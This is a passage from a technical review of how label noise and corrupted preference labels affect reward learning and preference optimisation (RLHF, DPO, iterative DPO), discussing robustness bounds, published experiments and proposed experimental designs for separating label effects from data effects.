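$C_{\text{cov}}$ measures how well the best possible data distribution μ could cover every policy in the class at once. Suppose there are 100 candidate policies, and each nearly always gives a different answer. A distribution spread evenly over the 100 answers gives each one a probability of 1%, so $C_{\text{cov}}$ is about 100, whatever the starting model tends to write. $\kappa_{\text{cov}}$ grows with the square root of $C_{\text{cov}}$, which is about 10 here.

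In the same example, suppose the reference policy gives the best answer once in 10,000 tries. The offline square root is then 100, and online feedback has the better coverage term. If the reference policy gives the best answer half the time, the offline square root is 1.4.

### Random flips and arbitrary corruption

If each label is also flipped at random with known probability $p$, the statistical error in both bounds grows by a factor of $1/(1-2p)$.

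The reason is easiest to see if each label counts as +1 or −1. Flipping multiplies the average label for a pair by $1-2p$, pulling it towards zero. The algorithm divides each label by $1-2p$, which restores the average but enlarges the random scatter by a factor of $1/(1-2p)$. At $p = 0.25$, every label counts as +2 or −2, and the statistical error doubles. Enough labels can remove the harm, but offsetting the larger error takes four times as many at $p = 0.25$, 25 times as many at $p = 0.4$, and 100 times as many at $p = 0.45$.

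Arbitrary corruption leaves an error of order α that more labels can't remove. For example, suppose 5% of labels are bad and raters choose response A over response B in 49.4% of comparisons. Honest raters might prefer A 52% of the time, with all the bad labels favouring B, or they might prefer A only 48% of the time, with 76% of the bad labels favouring A. Both cases produce exactly 49.4%, so even a million labels can't show which response honest raters prefer.

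When labels are both corrupted and flipped, the lasting error depends on which happens first. If the corruption comes first, the flips dilute it and the correction restores it to its original size, so the lasting error is of order α. If the corruption comes after the flips, the correction enlarges it to $\alpha/(1-2p)$. At $p = 0.25$, corruption added after the flips can therefore cause about twice as much lasting error.

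Weng and colleagues consider the case where software deliberately flips some answers to protect raters' privacy. The flip rate is known exactly in that case, but not when annotators make mistakes because they are tired.

Weng and colleagues prove that correcting for flips doesn't require a special loss, since ordinary cross-entropy reaches the same rate if the predicted probability $P$ of a label is replaced with $(1-p)P + p(1-P)$. The 2017 human-preferences study made the same adjustment when it assumed a 10% chance of a random answer, which corresponds to $p = 0.05$. For arbitrary corruption, however, their proof relies on a squared loss, because a single bad label can increase the cross-entropy without limit. Whether cross-entropy has a similar guarantee is an open question.

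The experiments used fixed feedback and a single flip rate of 38%. A small language model trained on 1,697 comparisons of financial advice won about 65% of comparisons against its starting version with each of the three losses tested. This supports the claim that the losses are equally good, but there were no runs on unflipped labels, so the experiments don't show how much the flips reduced performance.

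### Errors on particular pairs

Both bounds assume that every pair has the same chance α of a bad label, and α must be below one half. Margin noise in the RIME experiments breaks this assumption because it flips every label on the closest pairs and none on the others.

Label errors can do more damage when they are concentrated in some pairs than when they are spread evenly. In the proof, the α term is the square root of an average squared error. If every pair's average label is off by about α, the average squared error is about α². If a share α of the pairs is always wrong and the rest are right, the average squared error is about α, and the same argument gives a lasting error of √α. With 1% bad labels, the lasting error is 0.1 instead of 0.01.

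An earlier analysis by Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026), *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, covers an attacker who can inspect a fixed dataset and choose which pairs to alter, including the trajectories themselves. Their method repeatedly drops the comparisons that fit the current reward model worst and refits the model to the rest, much as RIME's filter does. It then trains a pessimistic policy. The method requires the share of bad data as an input.

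If the recordings cover all kinds of behaviour well, the guaranteed upper bound on the loss grows nearly in proportion to the share of altered pairs. Under weaker coverage assumptions, it grows with the square root or even the fourth root of that share. The fourth root of 1% is about 0.32, so in that case a few bad pairs can make the guarantee much weaker.

### Why the bounds don't rank the settings

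The setting with the smaller factor, κ or $\kappa_{\text{cov}}$, is not necessarily more robust. Both factors come from upper bounds, so an algorithm with the larger bound may still lose less in practice, and the hidden constants may differ.

The offline bound also concerns the plain reward, while the online bound concerns the penalised reward, so a policy could do well by one measure and poorly by the other. Weng and colleagues point out that a guarantee for one can often be converted into a guarantee for the other, but only under certain conditions. In its last step, the online algorithm also selects whichever policy from its rounds has the highest true penalised reward, which a developer could only estimate.

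The online bound shows that online feedback doesn't have to amplify wrong labels without limit. Its proof allows each new response to depend on all the earlier labels, so the bound covers the data effect as well as the label effect, and the lasting error is still only proportional to α. The bound holds even if the rule behind the bad labels changes in response to earlier rounds.

This guarantee depends on deliberate exploration. The algorithm adds a term that pushes the policy away from responses the reference policy tends to write, so the policy keeps trying responses that wrong labels might otherwise have steered it away from. PEBBLE explores before the first label but has no equivalent term afterwards. The iterative training in the language-model experiments below also lacks one.

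### Graded preferences with noisy labels

In HelpSteer2, a dataset of paired chatbot responses, raters also recorded how strongly they preferred one response, on a seven-level scale from −3 to +3. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained reward models on these graded labels. Their method takes the difference $s$ between the predicted rewards of the two responses and learns six thresholds that divide the possible differences into seven levels. If $\zeta_k$ is the upper threshold of level $k$, the predicted probability of a label no higher than $k$ is

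$$P(z \le k) = \sigma(\zeta_k - s)$$

where σ is the logistic function. Training adjusts the thresholds together with the reward model.

They then corrupted a growing share of the labels, either by moving each one up or down one level with equal probability (a "systematic shift") or by replacing it with a random draw from all seven levels (random noise). The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a test set of response pairs, for reward models built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

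| Share of labels changed | Shifted by one level | Drawn at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.843 | 0.843 |
| 25% | 0.828 | 0.804 |
| 50% | 0.829 | 0.757 |
| 75% | 0.808 | 0.722 |
| 100% | 0.846 | 0.532 |

Shifting every label did no visible harm. But a one-level shift can never reverse a preference. At worst, it turns a slight preference into a tie or a tie into a slight preference. The name is also misleading, since the direction of each shift is random. As in the R4 test, the average label for each true level stays in the right order. Labels from a rater who always leaned towards the longer response would be a better test of systematic error.

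Random replacement is also milder than its percentages suggest. Three of the seven levels favour the originally preferred response, three favour the other, and one is a tie, so replacing half the labels reverses only 21% of the preferences and turns 7% into ties. In the bounds, α is 0.5 here, but the bad labels favour neither response, which is about the least harmful form of corruption.

Afsharrad and colleagues write that performance with 25% random labels matches the clean baseline. This holds on RM-Bench, where the score was 0.655 with random labels and 0.654 for the baseline, but on RewardBench the score fell by about four points. That drop could be partly chance, because the table gives no error bars and the results for shifted labels vary by nearly as much without any trend.

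Scores for single categories need to be interpreted more cautiously. A reward model trained entirely on random labels scored 0.668 on RewardBench's reasoning questions, higher than the 0.619 scored by the model trained with 50% random labels. Some of the accuracy in that category must therefore come from something other than the labels. Wrong-reward controls reveal the same problem in offline reinforcement learning.

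The noise test covered only the new method, so it can't show whether learning thresholds makes a reward model more robust than the usual Bradley-Terry loss does. The test also didn't include training a chatbot on any of the noisy reward models.

### Preference optimisation on flipped labels

Many developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. It treats the language model as a reward model by defining the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$ as

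$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

and putting this into the Bradley-Terry formula. For example, suppose training has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the other. With β = 0.1, the difference in reward is 0.14, and the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first response is 53%. A flipped label makes the model less likely to write the better response.

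Im and Li (2025) analyse DPO and two related losses on fixed datasets in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* They model the examples as two clusters in the language model's internal representation, with opposite correct answers. If the clusters are tight and far apart, the error stays near zero until the flip rate $p$ nears 50%. For loose clusters, the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to $1/(1-2p)^2$, the same factor as in the bounds of Weng and colleagues. As $p$ approaches one half, the error rises roughly linearly towards 50%.

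They tested this on statements about an AI's traits, flipping between 0% and 50% of the labels and averaging ten runs per setting. For "willingness to make acausal trades", Llama 3.1 represents the two kinds of statement 18.3 units apart, and accuracy held up at fairly high noise. The distance is 5.1 for "desire to remove safety precautions", and accuracy began to decline at much lower noise.

The distance also depends on the language model. The second pair of clusters was 3.3 units apart in a smaller Llama model, which was the least robust, and 7.2 units apart in a version of Llama 3.1 trained to follow instructions, which was the most robust. The same share of wrong labels can therefore harm one model but not another, even on the same dataset.

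Their theory applies after a limited number of training steps, before the model has fitted every example, including the mislabelled ones. The test measures only accuracy, which can stay high even when the model's responses get worse. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), label noise slightly raised the accuracy of one DPO variant while lowering the win rate of its responses.

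### The offline–online gap without added noise

Even without added noise, training on new responses usually works better than training on a fixed set. Tang and colleagues (2024) tested whether the data, the optimisation process, the loss function or model size could explain this gap. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) argues that this earlier work overlooked the quality of the reward model.

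The experiments compared ordinary DPO with iterative DPO on the same labelled dataset. Iterative DPO first fits a separate preference model to the labels. In each of three rounds, the current policy writes eight responses per prompt, the preference model picks the best and the worst, and DPO trains the policy on that pair. A larger gold reward model stood in for the true reward. It supplied the original labels through the Bradley-Terry formula and scored the final policies.

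Averaged over comparisons with the starting model's responses and with the dataset's preferred responses, DPO had a win rate of 63.3% and iterative DPO had 72.7%. The improvement is puzzling at first, because the preference model learned about preferences only from the same labels, and generating more responses can't add information about what the raters want.

Zhang and colleagues then removed the separate preference model and let the policy judge its own responses through the DPO reward, and the win rate fell to 66.8%. On these figures, about six of the nine points between DPO and iterative DPO depend on the separate model, and the other three or so come from the remaining differences, such as training on the policy's own responses.

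A separate model may learn preferences better because it is less able to memorise individual labels. When Zhang and colleagues replaced all the training labels with random ones, DPO fitted them almost perfectly, while the separate preference model did no better than guessing. This test used three passes through the data and ten times the learning rate of the main DPO runs, which made only one pass. Memorisation therefore probably played a smaller part in the main results.

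They also developed an offline method, DP3O, that trains the policy on the preference model's probabilities as well as the original labels. If the preference model gives a response a 60% chance of being better, the policy learns from that 60% instead of treating the response as certainly better. DP3O reached 68.0% without generating any new responses.

### Wrong labels before several rounds of training

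Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with 30% and 45% of the original labels flipped at random. The table shows average win rates in per cent.

| Method | No added flips | 30% flipped | 45% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| DP3O | 68.0 | 59.6 | 39.9 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 41.2 | 40.9 | 19.3 |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 61.8 | 44.2 | 12.8 |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 72.7 | 54.4 | 11.3 |

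With 30% of the labels flipped, iterative DPO still finished ahead of DPO, although the noise had hurt it more. With 45% flipped, iterative DPO made the model much worse, and its responses beat the starting model's only 17% of the time. DPO left the model roughly where it started, at 52%.

The noise was worse than the column headings suggest. The Bradley-Terry formula gives random answers on close pairs, and about 30% of the original labels already contradicted the gold reward model. Flipping 45% of the labels at random left about 48% of them wrong. A preference model trained on a few thousand such labels can easily learn a pattern unrelated to quality, or even one that favours bad responses.

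Iterative DPO then exaggerates this pattern. Picking the best and worst of eight responses selects those on which the preference model's errors are most extreme, much as an agent that tries many behaviours finds the most overrated one. DPO also treats each pick as a certain winner, even if the preference model was barely confident. DP3O avoids both problems because it generates no responses and keeps the uncertainty in its labels. Running iterative DPO with these softer labels at 45% noise would show how much of the collapse comes from treating uncertain picks as certain. Zhang and colleagues report results for that combination only without added label flips, where it reached 74.3%.

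This experiment varies noise in an offline and an iterative method, but the raters' labels are fixed in both, so it doesn't compare fixed feedback with online feedback. No rater sees the new responses. As in the R4 test, the policy trains against a frozen model, so no new labels can correct that model's errors.

### Fresh wrong labels in every round

Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, come closer to online feedback. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for three rounds. The first round used 12,000 comparisons from an existing human-labelled dataset. Before each later round, the current model wrote new responses, and a strong reward model labelled them. In every round, they flipped a share of the labels at random. The table shows the percentage of the time that the judge, a small OpenAI model called GPT-4.1 nano, preferred the trained model's responses to those of the starting model.

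| Labels flipped | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Change from round 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 | +5.7 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 | +2.9 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 | +0.2 |
| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 | −1.6 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 | −6.4 |

Fu and Xue conclude that errors accumulate over the rounds. The drop at 70% is weak evidence for this, because most labels there favour the worse response, and more training on them should make the model worse even if errors don't accumulate. The rows for 10% and 30% are more informative, because most of their labels are right, yet the third round still made the model worse. Without flips, the third round made the model better.

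A rough calculation supports the same conclusion. If flips only weakened the labels, a noise rate of $p$ should multiply the benefit of training by $1-2p$. The first round fits this well up to 50% noise. Its gain over the starting model was 8.2 points without flips, so we would expect gains of 6.6 points at 10% noise and 3.3 at 30%. The actual gains were 6.8 and 3.0. From the first round to the third, we would expect further gains of 4.6 and 2.3 points at the same noise levels, but the model gained only 2.9 and 0.2.

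A plausible cause of the shortfall is that iterative DPO uses each round's policy as the reference policy for the next. If wrong labels in the first round train the model to give vague answers, the second round's reference policy will also give vague answers, and the penalty for moving away from it will make the mistake harder to correct. The new responses will also be vaguer, so later comparisons may contain few clear answers from which the model could relearn.

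The shortfalls are small, however. With 1,000 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the table does not report the variation between training runs. The benefit of training also need not shrink in exact proportion to $1-2p$.

Fu and Xue propose using a weighted average of all earlier policies as the reference policy to remedy this. At 30% noise, this raised the third-round win rate from 53.2% to 58.9%. But the gain was larger without flips, from 63.9% to 70.8%, so the change seems to improve iterative training in general rather than specifically repair the damage from wrong labels.

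The first round can't serve as the fixed-feedback side of a comparison either, because by the third round the model has had three times as much training, on more data, with labels from a reward model instead of people. So neither this experiment nor Zhang and colleagues' compares fixed and online feedback under the same noise with everything else equal. Such a comparison would need something like paired label streams.

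## Experimental designs that separate label noise from exploration

What an experiment can show about noise depends on what it keeps constant. The table sorts the main experiments so far in this way.

| Experiment | Held fixed | Varied | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| R4 noise test, Kharyal and colleagues | Trajectories | Share of wrong ratings; loss function | Label effect on one dataset |
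| Six feedback types, Metz and colleagues | Pool of recorded behaviour | Feedback type; noise level | Label effect for each type |
| Quadruped label flips, Yang and colleagues | Recordings | Share of flipped labels; method | Label effect when the policy learns offline |
| Wrong-reward tests, Li, Misra and colleagues | Recordings | Reward; offline algorithm | Whether labels can matter on a dataset |
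| 2017 ablation, Christiano and colleagues | Correct labels | When raters give labels | Cost of early fixed collection, without noise |
| Retraining on frozen rewards, McKinney and colleagues | Number of comparisons | Training time between rounds of labels | Whether a reward model works for new agents |
| Crowd against simulated rater, Metcalf and colleagues | First-round clips | Who gives the labels | Label effect after one round; both effects later |
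| RIME, Cheng and colleagues | Online collection | Share of flipped labels; filter | Label and data effects combined |
| Feature-dependent noise, Li and colleagues | Online collection; label budget | Which pairs get wrong labels | Combined effects for each type of error |
| Iterative DPO, Zhang and colleagues | Original labelled dataset | Share of flipped labels; whether the policy writes new responses | How errors in a frozen preference model spread |
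| TPMM-DPO, Fu and Xue | Number of rounds | Share of flipped labels in every round | Combined effects over several rounds |

None of these experiments varies both the noise and the way feedback is collected while keeping everything else equal.

### Splitting the loss in two

Suppose an experimenter trains one agent online with correct labels and another with noisy labels. The runs produce two sets of labelled clips, $D_{\text{clean}}$ and $D_{\text{noisy}}$. Let $J(D, \text{labels})$ be the average true return of a new agent trained on a frozen reward model, where the reward model learned from the clips in $D$ with the given labels. The total cost of the noise is then

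$$J(D_{\text{clean}}, \text{clean}) - J(D_{\text{noisy}}, \text{noisy})$$

With a simulated rater, the experimenter can also put correct labels on the clips from the noisy run. This splits the cost into two parts:

$$\underbrace{J(D_{\text{clean}}, \text{clean}) - J(D_{\text{noisy}}, \text{clean})}_{\text{data effect}} + \underbrace{J(D_{\text{noisy}}, \text{clean}) - J(D_{\text{noisy}}, \text{noisy})}_{\text{label effect}}$$

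Here is an example with invented returns.

| | Correct labels | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| Clips from the clean run | 900 | 700 |
| Clips from the noisy run | 780 | 600 |

Noise lowers the return by 300 points in total, from 900 to 600. Changing the clips before the labels lowers it to 780 and then to 600, so the data effect is 120 and the label effect is 180. Changing the labels first lowers it to 700 and then to 600, so the label effect is 200 and the data effect is 100. Both splits are correct, and an experimenter who wants a single figure for each effect can average them, which gives 190 for labels and 110 for data.

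The fourth cell, clean-run clips with noisy labels, shows how much the two effects depend on each other. In this example they overlap slightly, since the separate losses of 120 and 200 add up to 320, more than the actual loss of 300. If the fourth cell were 850 instead of 700, the loss from wrong labels would be only 50 points on the clean run's clips, but 180 on the noisy run's. A test like R4's, with clips from all stages of an agent's training, could then miss most of the harm, because noise would be serious only on poor data.

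The data effect can also be negative. Noise that slows an agent down might improve the coverage of its clips, much as shorter training did in McKinney and colleagues' HalfCheetah test.

### The remainder

These returns all come from new agents. The original agents, which trained alongside the reward model, also learned from every earlier version of it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the original agents reach 950 with correct labels and 560 with noisy ones. Noise lowers their return by 390 points, 90 more than it does for the new agents. Neither the label effect nor the data effect, as defined here, includes those 90 points. They might come from behavior that an agent learned under an early, badly wrong reward model and never unlearned.

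Results from one grid world give good reason to expect a remainder. McKinney and colleagues found that averaging five reward models kept new agents from failing but hardly changed the original agents' performance. A change to the reward model can thus greatly affect new agents without showing up in the online run.

The relevant loss depends on what the reward model is for. McKinney and colleagues point out that someone who only needs a passable policy for the training environment can keep the original agent and discard the reward model. The relevant loss is 390 in that case, and 300 for someone who wants to use the reward model to train other agents.

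New agents also need the same amount of training in all four cells. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* recommends training a new policy for as many steps as the agent used during reward learning.

### One dataset with two sets of labels

The simplest design measures only the effect of label noise. The experimenter collects one set of clips, labels them correctly, then makes a copy and corrupts its labels. The experimenter trains a separate reward model on each version and uses each model to train new agents.

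When several methods are compared, they should all get the same wrong labels. *PLC-DPO* (2026), which tests ways of training language models on noisy preferences, does this by sharing one random seed across methods. At each noise rate, from 0% to 30%, every method sees the same swapped pairs. Otherwise one method might be unlucky and get its errors on the most informative pairs. (The 0% condition is not free of errors, since the original labels come from an existing dataset and the swaps come on top.)

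Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, applied this design on a large scale to study how the benefit of a reward model grows with the number of comparisons it learns from. A small language model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, forming 300,000 pairs. A reward model with 70 billion parameters served as the true reward. In the clean version, the response with the higher true reward always won. In the noisy version, they drew each pair's winner once at random, using probabilities from the Bradley-Terry formula, and 33.6% of the labels differed from the clean ones.

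For each size of reward model tested with label noise, the versions trained with and without noise had the same starting weights, order of comparisons and test responses. No policy was trained. The reward model either picked the best of up to 8,192 pre-generated responses to each of 128 new prompts or reweighted those responses. Any difference between the two versions must therefore come from the labels.

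Their theory gives an upper limit on the improvement in true reward from $M$ comparisons:

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here σ is the spread of true rewards, $K$ caps how far the policy may move from the starting model, and $p$ is the chance that a given response is relevant to a prompt. The limit is the same with and without noise because $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ responses, and even perfectly accurate labels give no information about the others.

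Aouad and colleagues construct a round-robin tournament, in which every response is compared with every other once, to show that noisy labels can come close to this limit. With 300,000 comparisons, each of 774 responses could be compared with the other 773, and its share of wins would be a fairly reliable score even if many individual results were wrong.

The experiment's setting was harder because each response appeared in only one pair, so errors could average out only if the reward model generalised across similar responses. The improvement still grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, as predicted. For the smallest reward model, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation between training sizes with clean labels and 95.1% with noisy ones.

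The study is a good example of how to isolate the effect of label noise, but its headline percentages don't measure how large that effect is. They describe the shape of the curve, not its height. Because the fit has a free starting point and slope, noise could halve the improvement at every size without changing the percentages. The noisy results also don't clearly favour $\sqrt{\log M}$ over $\log M$, which fitted slightly better for the smallest model.

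The theory also assumes that the pairs are chosen without any knowledge of the rewards. Online feedback breaks this assumption because earlier labels influence which pairs come next. Aouad and colleagues leave that case to future work.

### Relabelling the log of an online run

To fill all four cells, the experimenter needs a complete log of each online run:

1. Train one agent online with correct labels and another with noisy ones. Save every pair of clips, its label and the time of the query.
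2. Give the noisy run's clips correct labels, using the true reward.
3. Give the clean run's clips noisy labels, using the same error process as in the noisy run.
4. Fit a fresh reward model to each of the four labelled sets and freeze it.
5. Train several new agents on each reward model and compare their true returns.

Relabelling costs almost nothing with a simulated rater. Most of the expense is in the last step.

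The noisy labels in the two rows differ because the errors in the noisy run influenced which clips came later, while the fresh errors on the clean run's clips did not. If a wrong label in the noisy run favoured a headlong dive, for example, the log contains both that label and the many dives that followed it. A fifth set of labels can test whether this difference matters. The experimenter relabels the noisy run's clips from scratch, with new errors drawn at the same rate. If new agents do better with the redrawn errors, part of the harm came from the match between the original errors and the behaviour they produced.

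With human raters, nobody can supply the correct labels. A second group could relabel the clips, but the comparison would measure only how much the choice of raters matters. Showing old clips out of order could also change the raters' standards, as the virtual-dog experiment suggests.

### Pairing two learners

Unlike a relabelled log, which is fixed, an online learner's data change as it trains. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, developed a design that keeps this change but removes the learner's control over it. They took the idea from a 1963 psychology experiment by Held and Hein, who coupled two kittens so that both saw the same things but only one chose where to go. Only that kitten developed adequate vision.

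In the machine version, called tandem learning, an active agent plays an Atari game and learns from its own experience. A passive agent with the same architecture but different starting weights learns from the same batches of data in the same order. It plays only when the experimenters test it.

The passive agent generally failed to learn well from data that were good enough for the active one. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average. In a variant, the passive agent started as an exact copy of a trained agent and then trained on new data from that agent's frozen policy. Its performance still collapsed in all but the easiest games.

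Ostrovski and colleagues attribute this mainly to gaps in the data. The active agent rarely takes actions it rates poorly, so the passive agent has little data on them and may overrate some. The active agent corrects such errors by trying the actions it overrates. In another test, the passive agent also played and learned from a mixture of its own data and the active agent's. It did much better when 10% to 20% of the mixture was its own, and the performance gap disappeared when half was.

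The rewards in these experiments were the game's own and contained no errors. This matters for anyone who wants to use the design to study noise, because a passive agent with noisy labels may do worse than the active agent simply because it is passive. The comparison needs two passive learners:

1. An active agent trains online with correct labels.
2. Two passive learners receive its experience and its labelled clips in the same order. One gets the correct labels and the other gets noisy ones. Each fits its own reward model and trains its own policy.
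3. The difference between the two passive learners is the label effect on data that change as they would online.
4. The experimenter repeats the procedure with an active agent that learns from noisy labels.

Comparing the passive learners that had correct labels across the two runs then gives the data effect. Ostrovski and colleagues recommend tandem learning for this kind of analysis because the data change realistically but don't depend on the learner under study. They used it to compare learning algorithms and did not study label noise.

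The main weakness is that passive agents may do so badly that noise can't make them much worse. Letting them collect some of their own data would help, but it would also bring back part of the data effect the design is meant to remove.

A version that needs less compute makes only the reward model passive. A second reward model receives the same clips with noisy labels, but no agent trains on it. This shows after which round the two models begin to rank behaviour differently, but not how much return an agent would lose.

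### Crossing noise with collection

The direct way to test whether noise does more harm online is to run every noise level with both fixed and online feedback. The rater, number of labels, reward model and training algorithm must be the same in both settings.

The experimenter also has to choose the clips for the fixed setting. Taking them from the log of the clean online run connects this design to the four cells. With the invented returns from before, noise lowers the online agents' return by 390 points, from 950 to 560, and the fixed-feedback agents' return by 200 points, from 900 to 700. The 190-point difference between these drops is the sum of the data effect measured under noisy labels (100) and the remainder (90).

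Using clips from the start of training, as in the 2017 ablation, could give a different result. Suppose new agents then scored 400 with correct labels and 220 with noisy ones. Noise would lower their score by 180 points, less than half of the 390 points lost online. But that loss would be 45% of the clean score, compared with 41% online. Researchers could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same runs, depending on whether they report points or percentages.

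*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows how to vary only the way data is collected. The researchers trained language models offline and online with the same loss function on four preference datasets. The offline version learned from the responses in the dataset, while the online version learned from responses that the current policy wrote and a preference model trained on the same dataset judged.

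Tang and colleagues compared the online and offline versions at equal Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model. Training usually improves a policy at first, then makes it worse as the policy exploits errors in the labels or the preference model. Comparing policies after the same number of steps could therefore compare one method before its peak with the other after its peak. At equal divergence, the online version generally did better, and its peak was higher on all four datasets. The comparison somewhat favoured the offline version, because they pooled its results from many settings but used one fixed group of settings for the online version.

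Adding noise to this experiment would require choosing where the errors come from. If the experimenter flips labels in the original dataset, the online version's preference model learns the errors and repeats them when it labels new responses. If a rater labels the new responses and makes mistakes, later labels can correct earlier ones. Only feedback from the rater is online in the sense used for robots and games.

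### Noise early or late

Another design keeps the feedback online and varies when the errors occur. One group of agents gets noisy labels in the first half of the label budget, and another gets them in the second half. A third group gets correct labels throughout, and a fourth gets noisy labels throughout. The halves should be divided by number of labels rather than by training time, because many methods collect more labels early on, and dividing by time would give the first group more wrong labels than the second.

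If the data effect is large, early errors should do more harm than later ones, because they affect everything the agent shows the rater afterwards. Existing methods give some reason to expect this. Kharyal and colleagues collect ratings most often at the start, partly to limit the influence of the reward model's random starting weights, so early errors would affect the labels meant to correct that influence. Cheng and colleagues found that an agent's tendency to forget its initial exploration is a more serious problem when feedback is noisy.

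But early errors could also be worse because early clips show clumsy behaviour and late clips show skilled behaviour, and mistakes about one may matter more than mistakes about the other. To check this, the experimenter can take the log of the clean run, corrupt either the early or the late labels, and train a new agent on each version, so that the clips are the same in both cases. If early errors are much worse than late ones online but no worse on the log, the harm probably comes from their effect on the agent's exploration.

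The early-noise group also tests whether later online feedback can correct the errors that early noise caused in the reward model. If it can, the group's return should catch up with the clean group's once its labels are correct. If a gap remains after many rounds, the agent may have stopped producing the behaviour whose labels would correct the reward model.

### Label budgets, test sets and seeds

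All of these designs can fail if the groups differ in something besides noise. One risk is the number of labels, as the first set of RIME results showed. Groups with equal label budgets can still differ in how many clips they use. Kharyal and colleagues gave each method the same number of ratings or comparisons, but each comparison shows two clips, so the comparison methods used twice as many. If raters can skip questions, the experimenter also has to decide whether skipped questions count towards the budget.

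In R4's online runs, the older methods kept their usual schedules of questions because R4's schedule did not improve them and sometimes made them worse. This is fair to each method, but they then differ from R4 in schedule as well as loss function.

To compare reward models, the experimenter needs to test them all on the same set. Aouad and colleagues used the same pool of responses for every model. For a robot task, the experimenter could build this set from clips of the clean run, the noisy run and a skilled agent, choosing them before anyone sees the results. To compare agents, the experimenter needs a wrong-reward control, which shows how far the return can fall.

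Most published noise tests have too few runs to split the loss reliably. Suppose returns vary between runs with a standard deviation of 200, slightly above R4's 173 on walker-walk. The invented label effect of 180 then has a standard error of 126 with five runs per cell and 40 with 50 runs. Reducing the standard error of the 20-point overlap between the two effects to 10 would take about 1,600 runs per cell. Using the same seeds in every cell can reduce these standard errors, but only if runs with the same seed stay similar after their labels differ.

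Agents trained on the same reward model share its errors, so their returns are not independent. McKinney and colleagues trained five new agents on each of ten reward models, so their 50 returns per setting are not 50 independent results. Suppose the returns have a standard deviation of 200, with half the variance coming from the reward models and half from agent training. The average then has a standard error of 49, compared with 28 if each of the 50 agents had its own reward model.

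The significance tests for R4's online runs appear to count several returns from the same run as independent samples. On walker-walk, R4 reached a final return of 737 and QPA reached 627, with a reported p-value of 0.005. That value matches a test on 50 returns per method, but each method had only five runs. Counting each run once gives a p-value of about 0.4. R4's lead over PEBBLE on the same task is much larger and would still be significant with each run counted once.

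### Moving a noise model to another setting

A crossed design also requires the same noise in both settings, which is difficult to achieve. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) groups users with similar tastes and learns one reward model per group from fixed feedback. Its simulated users label single clips as good or bad, whereas the five faulty raters from *B-Pref* compare pairs, so all five needed some adaptation to test the method.

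| Fault | In *B-Pref* | With good/bad labels on fixed clips |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | Flips some answers | Flips some labels |
| Short memory | Gives more weight to the end of each clip | The same, for one clip |
| Skipping | Skips a pair if both clips are poor | Drops labels at random |
| Calling pairs equal | Declares a tie if the clips are close | Gives an uncertain label if the score is near the good/bad boundary |
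| Random choice | Errs more often the closer the two clips are | Errs more often the closer the score is to the boundary |

Skipping changed the most. In *B-Pref*, skipping depends on the agent's current performance and changes which behaviour the reward model learns about. Random omission shrinks the dataset without favouring any behaviour, so a method that tolerates it has not been tested against skipping as defined in *B-Pref*. Dropping clips with low scores would be a closer imitation, but with good/bad labels it would remove mostly "bad" clips and leave the reward model few to compare with the "good" ones.

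Random choice kept its form but became much more severe. The user's score for a clip lies between 0 and 1, the boundary is 0.5, and the chance of a "good" label is

$$P(\text{good}) = \sigma\big(\beta(S - 0.5)\big)$$

where $S$ is the score, σ is the logistic function and β is 1 at the lower noise level. Even a perfect clip with a score of 1 gets a "good" label only 62% of the time. In the original version, a large gap between two returns makes errors rare. Here the scores are too close together for that, so this rater comes close to guessing on every clip.

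Kim and colleagues picked one of the five faults at random for each label. This altered 16% of the labels at the lower noise level and 28% at the higher. Random choice alone accounts for between 7.6 and 10 of the 16 percentage points. The test is still a reasonable check of whether their method works despite bad labels, but most of those labels are close to random, and the results provide little information about the *B-Pref* faults.

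Margin noise has a similar problem because it depends on the learner's current reward model. The safest choice for a crossed design is an error rule that depends only on the clips, with every threshold fixed in advance. The experimenter can then check the noise by plotting the share of wrong labels against the true difference in return, separately for fixed and online feedback. If the two curves differ, the noise differs too, even if the overall error rates are equal.
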